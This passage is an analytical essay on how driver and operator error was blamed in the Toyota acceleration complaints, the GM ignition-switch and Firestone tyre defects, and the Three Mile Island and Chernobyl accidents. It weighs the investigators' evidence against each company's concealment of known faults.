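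Event data recorders, which store a few seconds of information before a crash, offered more direct evidence. NHTSA inspected 58 Toyotas after reported incidents. Six had no usable data and 12 turned out not to involve unintended acceleration, which left 40. A floor mat had trapped the pedal in one. In the other 39, NHTSA thought the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal:

- The recorder registered no braking in 29 cases, and braking only in about the last second in six.
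- The accelerator signal was steady or rising in 35.
- Twenty-four of the incidents happened during parking.
- Twenty-four of the drivers were 65 or older.

The recorder stored the voltage from the accelerator sensor, not the position of the driver's foot, so a false signal could look like a pressed pedal. But the brake-light switch provided a separate check, and a faulty accelerator sensor would not explain why that switch stayed off while a driver was supposedly braking hard.

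The sample was also limited to cars that NHTSA could reach and whose recorders might hold data, and minor impacts often didn't trigger a recording. Even in a random sample of 40 incidents, finding no electronic runaways would be compatible with electronic faults causing up to about 7% of all incidents. The recorder data support pedal misapplication as the usual cause, but they don't rule out a rare electronic one.

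Investigators may also have become too confident. According to the National Academies, NHTSA used criteria from the 1989 study to identify complaints that looked like pedal misapplication. ProPublica quotes Allan Kam, a former NHTSA enforcement lawyer, as saying that investigators treated the study as "the gold standard" and developed a bias against drivers' complaints. In the cars tested for that study, cruise control was the only electronic system that could open the throttle, but in Toyota's newer cars a computer controlled the throttle all the time.

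### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma in a 2005 Camry when, she said, it would not slow down. The car hit an embankment, badly injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Her lawyers pointed to long skid marks as evidence that she had been trying to stop.

Two software experts testified against Toyota at the trial in October 2013. Michael Barr, whose team had studied the source code for much longer than NASA had, said that corruption of a single bit of memory could stop an important software task. The computer might then hold the throttle open while other parts of the program kept running. He said the backup checks would miss some of these failures, and that if the driver was already braking, one check might not act until she took her foot off the brake. Toyota had told NASA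 that the memory was protected against such errors, but Barr said it was not. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University criticised the program's structure, including its more than 10,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change.

Barr's team had deliberately caused the failure in test cars, so the mechanism was more than speculation. But nobody recovered a record of it from Bookout's Camry, and according to Barr, it could have happened without leaving one.

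The jury found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million in compensation, and found that the company had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages. The jurors thought it more likely than not that a defect in the car had caused the crash, but their verdict did not identify the bit that failed, establish how often such failures happen, or show what the drivers in NHTSA's sample had done. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over a fatal crash in a 2006 Camry. That case was mainly about the lack of a brake override, a system that cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals.

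NASA's study and the verdict don't contradict each other. NASA looked for a cause of thousands of complaints and didn't find one, while Barr described a fault that could explain a particular crash with signs of braking. It seems reasonable to think both that Toyota's software was less safe than it should have been and that most of the drivers who complained had pressed the wrong pedal.

### What Toyota concealed

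In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation by federal prosecutors in New York. The prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud but agreed to drop the charge if it kept to the terms of the settlement for three years.

Toyota admitted misleading the public about the floor mats and the sticking pedals. After the San Diego crash, it said its recall had dealt with the root cause, although it knew that some models outside the recall had similar problems with mats. It had changed the sticking pedal's design in Europe and planned the same change in the United States. It then cancelled the American change and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA would not find out. It later gave the agency a misleading account of when it had learned of the problem.

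Toyota made no admission about its electronics. Its concealment is a good reason to distrust its assurances, but it isn't evidence of a software fault. It also shows how a true finding about many drivers can protect a manufacturer from questions about other drivers' complaints. If pedal errors really did cause thousands of complaints, the company can plausibly blame the next one on the driver too.

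### The Tesla petitions

In 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor who had bet against Tesla's shares, petitioned NHTSA to investigate reports of sudden acceleration in Tesla's electric cars. The agency reviewed more than 200 complaints and rejected the petition in January 2021. It said the evidence pointed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal in every crash for which data were available. Drivers had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down in 97% of those crashes, and the logs recorded no braking in 90%.

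The Tesla evidence is similar to Toyota's but more detailed. Much of it came from logs that Tesla collected, so outsiders have to rely on the company whose cars are in question for the data. Another petition in 2023 asked NHTSA to reconsider, on the theory that an electrical disturbance could make the motor accelerate by itself. That theory needs to explain why the accelerator sensors would register a hard press at the same moment.

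### Designing for the wrong pedal

NHTSA treated pedal misapplication as a problem that car design might help reduce. It measured the 2002 Camry and found that the new accelerator felt somewhat like the brake and sat closer to it than before, though the agency had no evidence that this had caused more errors. The U.S. Department of Transportation said that NHTSA would research whether better pedal placement and design could reduce mistakes. A brake override can't help a driver who is pressing only the accelerator, because it works only when the driver presses the brake.

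Japan has gone further, partly because it has many older drivers. In April 2019 an 87-year-old man drove through a crossing in the Ikebukuro district of Tokyo, killing a woman and her three-year-old daughter. He insisted that his car had malfunctioned. The court found, partly from the car's recorded data, that he had pressed the accelerator, and sentenced him to five years in prison.

A UN regulation that took effect in June 2025 sets a standard for systems that counter pedal errors. In the test, a stationary car faces an obstacle 1 or 1.5 metres away, and someone presses the accelerator fully. The system must prevent the collision or limit the impact speed to at most 8 km/h and at least 30% below what it would have been without the system. Japan will require such systems on new models of passenger cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028, and on imported ones a year later.

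This standard covers cars starting from rest with an obstacle in front of them, so it would not necessarily have prevented the Ikebukuro deaths. It does cover a common kind of parking accident, in which the driver presses the accelerator by mistake. Despite the driver's error, a car that will accelerate at full power into a wall a metre away can also have a design defect, because available systems would prevent or soften the impact.

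## How did driver blame hide the GM ignition switch and Firestone tire defects?

When GM's ignition switch or Firestone's tyres failed, the crash seemed to have an ordinary explanation. If a switch slipped out of "run" and the car hit a tree, it looked as though a careless driver had run off the road. A tyre that came apart looked like one its owner had neglected. In the disputes over unintended acceleration, data from crash recorders mostly supported the manufacturers. A few recorders in GM cars held evidence against the company from 2005 onwards, but GM did not begin a recall until February 2014.

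### A key that turned too easily

GM used the switch in several small cars, chiefly the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt. Inside it, a spring pushes a plunger into a notch to hold the key in position. GM's specification called for a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of "run". Many of the switches needed far less. The fault worked in this order:

1. A heavy key ring, a jolt or the driver's knee turns the key to "accessory" while the car is moving.
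2. The engine stops, and the steering and brakes lose their power assistance. The driver can still turn the wheel, but only with much more effort.
3. The airbag computer disables the front airbags, because it treats a car that isn't in "run" as parked.
4. The car hits something, and the front airbags do not inflate.

A rough calculation shows how little it could take. Suppose a driver's keys weigh 200 grams and hang 3 centimetres to one side of the switch's centre. Their torque is

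0.2 × 9.8 × 0.03 ≈ 0.059 newton-metres, or 5.9 newton-centimetres

A pothole that briefly doubled their apparent weight would raise this to about 12, enough to turn a switch that gave way at 10 but not one that met the specification. The keys' distance from the centre matters as much as their weight. GM's key had a long slot for the ring, which let the other keys hang to one side, while a round hole would have kept them nearer the centre. An internal General Motors chronology (2014) shows that the company considered changing the slot to a hole in June 2005, but it did not change the key until August 2009.

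The order of events could also differ. General Motors' *Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), an internal presentation, notes that the cars in the reported crashes had left the road or hit something small shortly before the main impact. In some crashes the stall may have sent the car off the road, while in others the driver may have left the road for an unrelated reason and the bumps then turned the key just before the car reached a tree. In July 2005 a 16-year-old in Maryland who had been drinking, was speeding and wore no seat belt died when she drove a Cobalt into a tree. The recorder showed the ignition in "accessory". Her drinking and speeding probably caused the crash, but they did not explain why the airbag had not inflated. Courts had accepted since *Larsen* that a carmaker could be liable for injuries a defect added to a crash it did not cause, but a police officer who knew the driver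 was drunk and speeding had little reason to look for a defect as well.

### Candice Anderson's conviction

Candice Anderson was 21 when her Saturn Ion left a road in Van Zandt County, Texas, on 15 November 2004 and hit a tree. Her fiancé, Mikale Erickson, died, and she was severely injured. According to Legal News (2014), the authorities found no skid marks and concluded that she was at fault. Her lawyers, Hilliard Law, acknowledge that neither she nor Erickson was wearing a seat belt and that police found a trace of Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, in her system. She believed she was to blame and pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide. The court gave her five years' probation and 260 hours of community service, and she had to pay for Erickson's funeral.

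The missing skid marks could have meant that the driver never braked, or that she pressed the brake pedal without power assistance and couldn't lock the wheels. The Xanax made the first explanation look more likely, and nobody at the scene knew of a reason to consider the second.

Gardner Business Media's *Judge Overturns Homicide Conviction Linked to Faulty GM Ignition Switch* reports that Anderson pleaded guilty five months after an internal GM investigation had blamed the switch for her crash. GM did not tell her. She found out in 2014 from Erickson's mother, who had asked NHTSA about the crash. The former district attorney who had helped convict Anderson then wrote that "no action or omission of Ms. Anderson" had caused it, according to ABA Journal's *Ex-prosecutor seeks pardon for woman convicted after crash*. In November 2014, Judge Teresa Drum reviewed more than 60 exhibits and acquitted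 Anderson, finding that she had proven her innocence (Claims Journal, 2014).

### "Customer convenience"

GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent to dealers, but not to customers, in February 2005. The notice warned of a possible "stall", correctly attributed it to the switch's low torque, and said customers should take unessential items off their key chains.

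Three months after Anderson's crash, GM had diagnosed the switch, and its remedy was to ask drivers to carry fewer keys. In March, engineers took two "best solutions" to a committee, but neither improved the switch itself. GM had closed an earlier complaint that the key could turn while driving, on the grounds that the part met requirements, though it did not.

Valukas's explanation was that GM's staff saw stalls as a matter of "customer convenience". Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes the report as calling them "something annoying but not particularly problematic". Under that classification, committees could reasonably ask whether a repair was worth the money. For a safety defect, the law would have required GM to notify NHTSA within five business days. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that the engineers who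 investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags.

GM's choice of words helped keep the matter in that category. A draft service bulletin said the cars could "stall", but GM removed the word from the version it sent to dealers and NHTSA in December 2005, as CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) recounts. That June, GM had publicly assured customers that the switch was not a safety problem.

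The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) calls the report "an elaborate whitewash". It points out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case in 1976 over a part whose failure stopped the car. The objection is strong because losing the engine and power steering at speed is dangerous even if every airbag works, so the engineers' ignorance about airbags can explain only part of the delay. That ignorance is also hard to reconcile with GM reportedly having blamed the switch for Anderson's crash by 2007, unless one part of the company knew something that another did not. Valukas was also not a disinterested outsider, since his firm later represented GM in its settlement with federal prosecutors.

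### Two switches with one part number

In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the weak switch, authorised a new plunger and spring that made the key harder to turn. He did not change the part number, and GM did nothing for the cars already on the road.

From 2007, GM staff were investigating Cobalts whose airbags had not inflated, and they found far fewer such crashes in cars from model year 2008 onwards. The unchanged part number implied that the switch was the same in every year and so could not explain the difference. This looked like good evidence against the correct explanation. DeGiorgio made the problem worse by telling the investigators that he had never changed the switch. He later said under oath that he did not remember authorising the change. According to Fortune (2014), Valukas considered DeGiorgio's decision to keep the old number deliberate.

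The Center for Auto Safety says the supplier had designed both a short and a long plunger by 2001, and that the 2006 repair used the long one, so a feasible alternative existed before the cars went on sale. Valukas did not establish who chose the short plunger, which is a weakness in an account that focuses so heavily on one engineer.

People outside GM worked out the problem with much less information than the company had. In October 2006 a Cobalt with a 17-year-old driver hit a telephone box and two trees in St. Croix County, Wisconsin. Both passengers died, no airbags inflated, and nobody was wearing a seat belt (Edwards, Beech and Plume, 2014). State trooper Keith Young reconstructed the crash, connected the ignition position to the airbags, and sent his report to NHTSA. A crash investigation commissioned by NHTSA also noted that the switch had moved. In 2014, House committee staff found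 that the agency had enough information to identify a potential defect in 2007 but never explored the link (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review*, 2014).

It took a lawsuit to reveal that the switch had been changed without a new part number. Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt went out of control on a wet road. She had taken it to a dealer a few days earlier because the engine had cut out. Her parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer took her switch apart, compared it with a newer one that had the same part number, and found that the internal parts were different. The lawyer questioned DeGiorgio about this in April 2013, and GM took another ten months to begin the recall.

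The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) alleges that GM staff knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that they concealed this from NHTSA and the public because they wanted to have answers ready for every likely question first. GM admitted failing to disclose the defect and agreed to forfeit $900 million, and prosecutors deferred the case. GM had estimated internally that repairing 709,741 cars would cost $14.2 million to $37.7 million, or about $20 to $53 a car.

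### Fifteen deaths or 124?

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2015). A GM-financed compensation fund run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

The fund required less proof than a criminal prosecution would. A claimant had to show that the switch was the probable cause of the death or injury, and could use circumstantial evidence such as photographs and repair records. Feinberg rejected claims in which the front airbags had inflated, because that meant the ignition had been in "run". He ignored the driver's negligence, so a family could receive money even if the driver had been drunk or speeding.

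The higher figure seems closer to the truth, since GM had a reason to count narrowly, but neither is exact. Scrapyards had crushed many of the cars long before anyone thought to examine their switches, so some families probably had valid claims but couldn't prove them. The fund was strict, though, and rejected more than 90% of the 4,343 claims it received.

GM acknowledged the defect nine years and three months after Anderson's crash. In a 2005 notice to dealers, it had admitted the switch's low torque but had not connected it with any injury.

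### How a tread comes off

Firestone's ATX and Wilderness AT tyres were standard equipment on many Ford Explorers, which went on sale in 1990 and became the best-selling sport utility vehicles (SUVs) in the United States. These radial tyres had two steel belts under the tread, with rubber between them. According to NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001), the failures started at the edge of the upper belt, where the cut ends of the steel cords stick poorly to rubber. Small cracks grew for several years, first along the edge and then between the belts. Eventually the tread and upper belt could tear off, usually at high speed. The driver then lost some control of the vehicle, especially if a rear tyre had failed, and a tall vehicle that slid sideways could roll over.

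Tyre makers slow these cracks with a strip of rubber called a belt wedge. Firestone's wedges were generally thinner than its competitors'. In 1993 and 1994 it also reduced the specified thickness of the rubber between the belts from 0.025 to 0.021 inches. It improved the wedge in spring 1998 and restored the thicker rubber in August 1999. Firestone called the wedge change "continuous improvement" and recalled no tyres at the time, much as GM later changed its switch without recalling any cars.

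### Were the owners neglecting their tyres?

The first American claim against Firestone for a crash of this kind concerned an accident in September 1993. Complaints from Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries reached Ford in 1997, and engineers from both companies went there in 1999. Firestone concluded that most of the tread separations came from "low inflation pressures, improper repairs, and long tread life".

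This diagnosis was plausible, and some owners probably had neglected their tyres. A soft tyre flexes more with each rotation, so it runs hotter and its cracks grow faster, particularly in desert heat. Even the official American recall notice, reproduced in Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Firestone/tread separation*, mentions low pressure, high speed and hot weather as contributing factors.

But owners neglect other companies' tyres too. Ford fitted Goodyear tyres to about half of its new Explorers between 1995 and 1997, and NHTSA found that the Firestones it was investigating had a far worse record of tread separation. It also collected tyres at random from southern states and examined them with shearography, which reveals hidden separations. The cracks in the Firestones were much more severe than those in competing tyres. As with Chapanis's bombers and C-47s, the equipment differed more than the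 users did. Owner neglect could explain the difference only if people who happened to get Firestones were much worse at looking after their tyres.

Ford and Firestone had already missed a chance to find the tyre defect. In September 1999 they began a survey that gathered 243 tyres from 63 vehicles in the American Southwest. Firestone's staff inspected all of them by eye but cut open only seven, six of which had separations between the belts. In April 2000 Firestone told Ford that the survey had "revealed no deficiencies", and Ford was about to close its investigation.

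Sam Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, noticed a pattern of tread failures and told NHTSA about 21 cases in July 1998. He later sent more, but the agency did not open an investigation. In February 2000 KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast a report on fatal Explorer crashes, and viewers with similar experiences began calling the station and NHTSA. The agency opened its investigation on 2 May 2000, when it knew of 90 reports and four deaths. On 9 August Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres. It thought about 6.5 million of them were still in use.

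### Ford against Firestone

The companies' disagreement widened after the recall, as Ford blamed the tyre and Firestone blamed the Explorer as well. In May 2001 Firestone ended its business relationship with Ford after almost a century. The next day, Ford announced that it would replace every Wilderness AT tyre on its vehicles.

The recall covered every ATX tyre of one size, but only those Wilderness tyres of that size made at Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois. Limiting the recall this way implied a manufacturing problem, for which there was some evidence. About one in 400 of the tyres Decatur made in 1995 had been returned under warranty for tread separation by 2000. If tyres fail independently, about one in 100 cars with four of these tyres would have had at least one returned. Decatur had also been through a bitter labour dispute in the mid-1990s.

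Claybrook (2001), in *Firestone Report Reveals News Data Supporting Recall of Non-Decatur Wilderness AT Tires*, pointed out that customers had returned tyres from two other plants at essentially the same rate as those from Decatur. Joan Claybrook headed the consumer group Public Citizen, and her figure is weak evidence about treads in particular because it covered returns for any problem. A later and better analysis by NHTSA found that Wilderness tyres from those two plants were following the same failure trend as the recalled ATX tyres had at the same age. They had fewer failures so far because they were newer. The design was poor wherever Firestone built it, though production at Decatur may have made the tyres worse.

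Ford recommended 26 pounds per square inch (psi) for the Explorer, and internal documents suggest that it chose this partly because softer tyres made the vehicle less likely to tip in hard turns. Firestone later argued for 30 psi. A tyre that lost 5 psi would be at 21 under Ford's advice and 25 under Firestone's, so some of the "under-inflated" tyres were soft partly because their owners had followed the manual. NHTSA found fewer separations on Ford's Ranger pickups, which had a higher recommended pressure but generally carried lighter loads, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pressure.

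A tread separation was also much more likely to lead to a crash in an SUV than in a pickup, so NHTSA limited its October 2001 defect finding to tyres on SUVs. Firestone asked NHTSA to investigate the Explorer itself, but NHTSA refused in February 2002 because the data did not show that Explorers handled worse than other SUVs after losing a tread. That comparison leaves open whether SUVs as a class rolled over too easily.

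Firestone's expert, Sanjay Govindjee, concluded in February 2001 that no single factor had caused the separations. He said it was unrealistic to look for one when only fractions of a percent of the tyres had failed, according to The Auto Channel's *Firestone Confirms No Single Factor In Tire Failure* (2001). He may have been right about the causes, but that is no defence, because American law allows NHTSA to find a safety defect from a product's failure record alone, without identifying the design or manufacturing fault. Even a 0.1% failure rate across 14.4 million tyres would mean 14,400 failures. On the day NHTSA announced its finding, Firestone agreed to replace more tyres.

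By September 2001 NHTSA had received reports of 192 crash deaths, and the reported total eventually reached 271. The reports often did not identify the exact tyre.

### What the two firms could see

A separated tread is easier to identify after a crash than a slipped ignition switch, because it leaves a strip of rubber and steel on the road. The key's position can show that a switch slipped, but a rescuer may have turned the key. This difference helps to explain why Firestone took less time than GM to acknowledge its defect, just under seven years from the 1993 crash. Firestone and Ford also had reasons to expose each other, and each analysed the other's product and gave its findings to NHTSA, Congress and the press. GM had no such opponent, and until the Melton lawsuit nobody who wanted to prove the switch was at fault had compared the old part with the new one.

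The rivalry came late, however, and until 2000 blaming owners suited both companies. Ford replaced Wilderness tyres for free in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and South America, but did not tell NHTSA until the summer of 2000, after the agency had opened its investigation.

Congress responded with the TREAD Act, which President Clinton signed in November 2000. It required manufacturers to tell NHTSA about safety recalls abroad and to send it regular reports of claims involving deaths and injuries, so that the agency could spot patterns early. The act also led to the warning light that tells drivers when a tyre is soft, which addressed the part of the problem that owners were responsible for, keeping their tyres inflated.

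GM filed 2,004 of these death and injury reports on the cars in the ignition-switch recall, according to the Center for Auto Safety. Many presumably had nothing to do with the switch. The reporting system had no code for an ignition switch, and GM listed the component involved as "unknown" for both the Wisconsin crash and Brooke Melton's death.

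## Why were the operators blamed first at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl?

The people who first blamed the operators at both plants were pointing to real mistakes, which helped cause the accidents or made them much worse. Explaining why the operators' actions had seemed reasonable at the time took longer. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the control panel misled the operators, and a warning about the mistake they were likely to make had stalled inside the company that supplied the reactor. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, the operators did not know that the reactor's emergency shutdown could briefly raise its power, although the designers did.

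### The light at Three Mile Island

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling water. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost much of its water on 28 March 1979, in this sequence:

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down.
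2. The pressure fell again within seconds, but the valve stuck open and water kept escaping through it.
3. A light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the control system had commanded it to close.
4. Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit.
5. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water. Their training had taught them never to let it fill up, because without the cushion a pressure surge could damage the pipes. Within minutes they cut the emergency flow.
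6. The level was rising because water elsewhere in the circuit was boiling and pushing more water into the tank. The circuit as a whole was running dry.

The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected a leak and had a backup valve closed. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* describes a control room where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were out of their sight. The panel displayed pressure and temperature, but nothing directly showed that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. The commissioners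 thought a few fairly inexpensive improvements could have helped significantly.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

A similar accident had happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut the emergency cooling. The fuel was not damaged, because the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

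In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident under other circumstances. He urged the company to give operators clear instructions. Another department worried that leaving the pumps on could overfill the system, and nobody settled the question. Thirteen months later, the operators at Three Mile Island still had no new instructions. The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems but did not follow them through. The commission found the same problem at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

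Two crews had now faced a stuck valve and a rising pressuriser level, and both had turned off cooling that their reactors needed. Two cases are a small sample, but they make it hard to attribute the mistake to one unusually poor crew.

### What the inquiries concluded

Other investigators had already named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but said that this did not address the fundamental causes. It concluded that inappropriate operator action was "the major factor that turned this incident into a serious accident", and attributed that action to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Given these deficiencies, it was convinced that "an accident like Three Mile Island was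 eventually inevitable".

By "people-related problems and not equipment problems", a phrase from their report quoted in AIP's magazine *Physics Today*, the Kemeny commissioners meant the people who ran the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, as well as the operators. In the commission's *Attitudes and Practices*, an NRC director, Roger Mattson, describes a "mindset" in which the operator was "a force for good". Analysts who left operators out of their calculations thought they were being cautious, because they assumed that a person could only improve matters.

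The inquiries also differed in emphasis. Time's *Human error is to blame* reported on a four-month NRC investigation, while Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, was showing visitors a film that blamed equipment failures and ambiguous instruments as well as operators. The utility had an obvious interest in spreading the blame because it had trained the operators, while the NRC had an interest in concentrating it. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), the GAO, Congress's auditor, compared eight investigations and found that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

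The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission, went further in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly coupled that each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. He thought such systems were bound to have serious accidents occasionally, however good the operators were. This explains the confusion in the control room well, and Elish also treats these operators as a moral crumple zone. But Davis-Besse weakens Perrow's claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident, because Dunn had described the danger in writing. The more ordinary explanation, that Babcock & Wilcox did not act on a warning, seems to explain more of this case.

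### How a shutdown could raise the power

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a steam bubble. In most Western reactors, water also slows the neutrons, so boiling tends to weaken the reaction.

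The effect on reactivity, which measures how strongly the chain reaction is tending to grow, is roughly

change in reactivity = void coefficient × change in steam percentage

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reports that in an RBMK with partly used fuel, each additional percentage point of steam raises reactivity by 0.0002 to 0.00025. A reactor is controllable because a small share of its neutrons, about 0.005 in this case, appear only after a delay. If reactivity rises above that share, power can multiply within a fraction of a second. At these values, a rise in steam of 20 to 25 percentage points would be enough, if nothing offset it. The effect was probably stronger that night because the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods.

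Control rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them into the core should stop the reaction. But most RBMK rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. As the rod started to descend, the graphite pushed the lower water out of the way. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the bottom of the core could speed up. At the rods' top speed of 0.4 metres per second, clearing 1.25 metres took

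1.25 / 0.4 ≈ 3.1 seconds

and full insertion took 18 seconds.

This was dangerous mainly when almost all the rods were out. The operators tracked the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. Studies after the accident found that a shutdown with a margin of 30 rods reduced reactivity strongly from the start, but a shutdown with a margin of seven increased it for the first eight seconds.

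### The test

On 25 April 1986, staff began reducing the power of Unit 4 for maintenance and a test. They wanted to know whether a turbine that was spinning down could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so they held the reactor at half power for another nine hours.

The test plan called for 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. Soon after midnight the power dropped to 30. The operators got it back up only to 200, partly because xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. They had to withdraw more and more control rods to compensate. They went ahead anyway and started the test at 1:23:04 a.m.

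At 1:23:40 an operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later the power was above 530 megawatts and climbing fast, and within seconds the surge was destroying the reactor. Two workers died that night and 28 more died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

### From Vienna to the revised report

Soviet experts presented their explanation at a meeting in Vienna that August. Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986), in *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, listed six dangerous violations by the staff and named the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely accepted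 this explanation. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, treated errors and violations as the major factors, although it mentioned the positive void coefficient and warned that some details would prove wrong.

Quite a few did. In 1992 INSAG went back over the charges in a second report, INSAG-7:

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
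|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts broke the rules | Withdrawn. No such rule existed, though it should have |
| An operator's error made the power fall to 30 megawatts | Withdrawn. The cause is unknown, and the control system may have malfunctioned |
| Staff disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident. Leaving it off for 11 hours still showed a poor attitude to safety |
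| Staff blocked an automatic shutdown that "would have saved the reactor" | Withdrawn. Procedures required blocking it at low power, and a shutdown then might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Staff disabled protection linked to the steam drums | Mostly withdrawn. Low-water protection still worked at a lower setting, though staff broke a rule by not resetting it |
| Staff ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade this, but the flow through some pumps exceeded the limits |
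| Staff let the reactivity margin fall too low | Upheld, but it mattered for a reason the operators did not know |
| Staff ran the test at the wrong power | Upheld, and criticised more severely than anything else they did |

One of the most damaging details also looks doubtful. Abagyan and colleagues wrote that at 1:22:30 an operator saw a printout showing a margin so low that he had to shut the reactor down immediately, and that the staff carried on anyway. A Soviet commission reported in 1991 that the computer had recorded the necessary data at that moment, but that specialists at another plant calculated the margin after the accident. They got eight rods, when the rules required at least 15. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the figure during the critical part of the test.

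The commission's report, which INSAG reprinted with its own, also rejected the idea that the violations were an extremely improbable combination. If each of the six violations had a one-in-ten chance of happening on a given night, and they were independent, all six would coincide on one night in a million. But if one of them made the other five almost certain, the chance would be close to one in ten. Several of the violations at Chernobyl were connected, since low power and xenon led the operators to withdraw the rods, which lowered the margin. Psychologists who had studied the plant's staff before and after the accident found them no better and no worse than staff elsewhere.

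### What the designers already knew

Engineers measured the rod problem in late 1983, more than two years before the accident, during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's Unit 4. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and said he would restrict how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but nobody imposed the restriction. INSAG attributes this to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

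An earlier warning came from the Leningrad plant, where an RBMK accident on 30 November 1975 released radioactivity. Officials attributed it to a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But a ministry commission set up afterwards called for urgent work on the emergency shutdown and on how steam affects reactivity. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's science, also wanted a faster shutdown system. No one told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real causes.

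A safer design was also feasible. The first draft of the RBMK, in 1965, had absorbing rods that spanned the whole core and 68 rods reserved for emergencies. Unit 4 was built with absorbers of five metres or less and 24 emergency rods. This account comes from the 1991 commission, whose chairman, Nikolai Shteynberg, had worked at Chernobyl and may have sympathised with its staff. However, many of the commission's criticisms rest on the designers' own documents, and INSAG shared several of them.

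Some Soviet experts blamed the design almost at once. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute told its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design had caused the accident, not the staff. Later that month, experts from the power ministry blamed the faulty rods in a written report. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government science council, which attributed the accident entirely to personnel errors. He was not neutral, because his institute shared responsibility for the reactor.

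Two of the power ministry's experts, A. A. Abagyan and V. S. Konviz, were also on the team that prepared the Vienna account two months later. The account's chapter on causes does not mention the rod flaw, but a careful reader could have inferred it from the priority safety measures. These include an order to keep every rod at least 1.2 metres inside the core, partly to stop reactivity from rising in the lower core as the rods came down.

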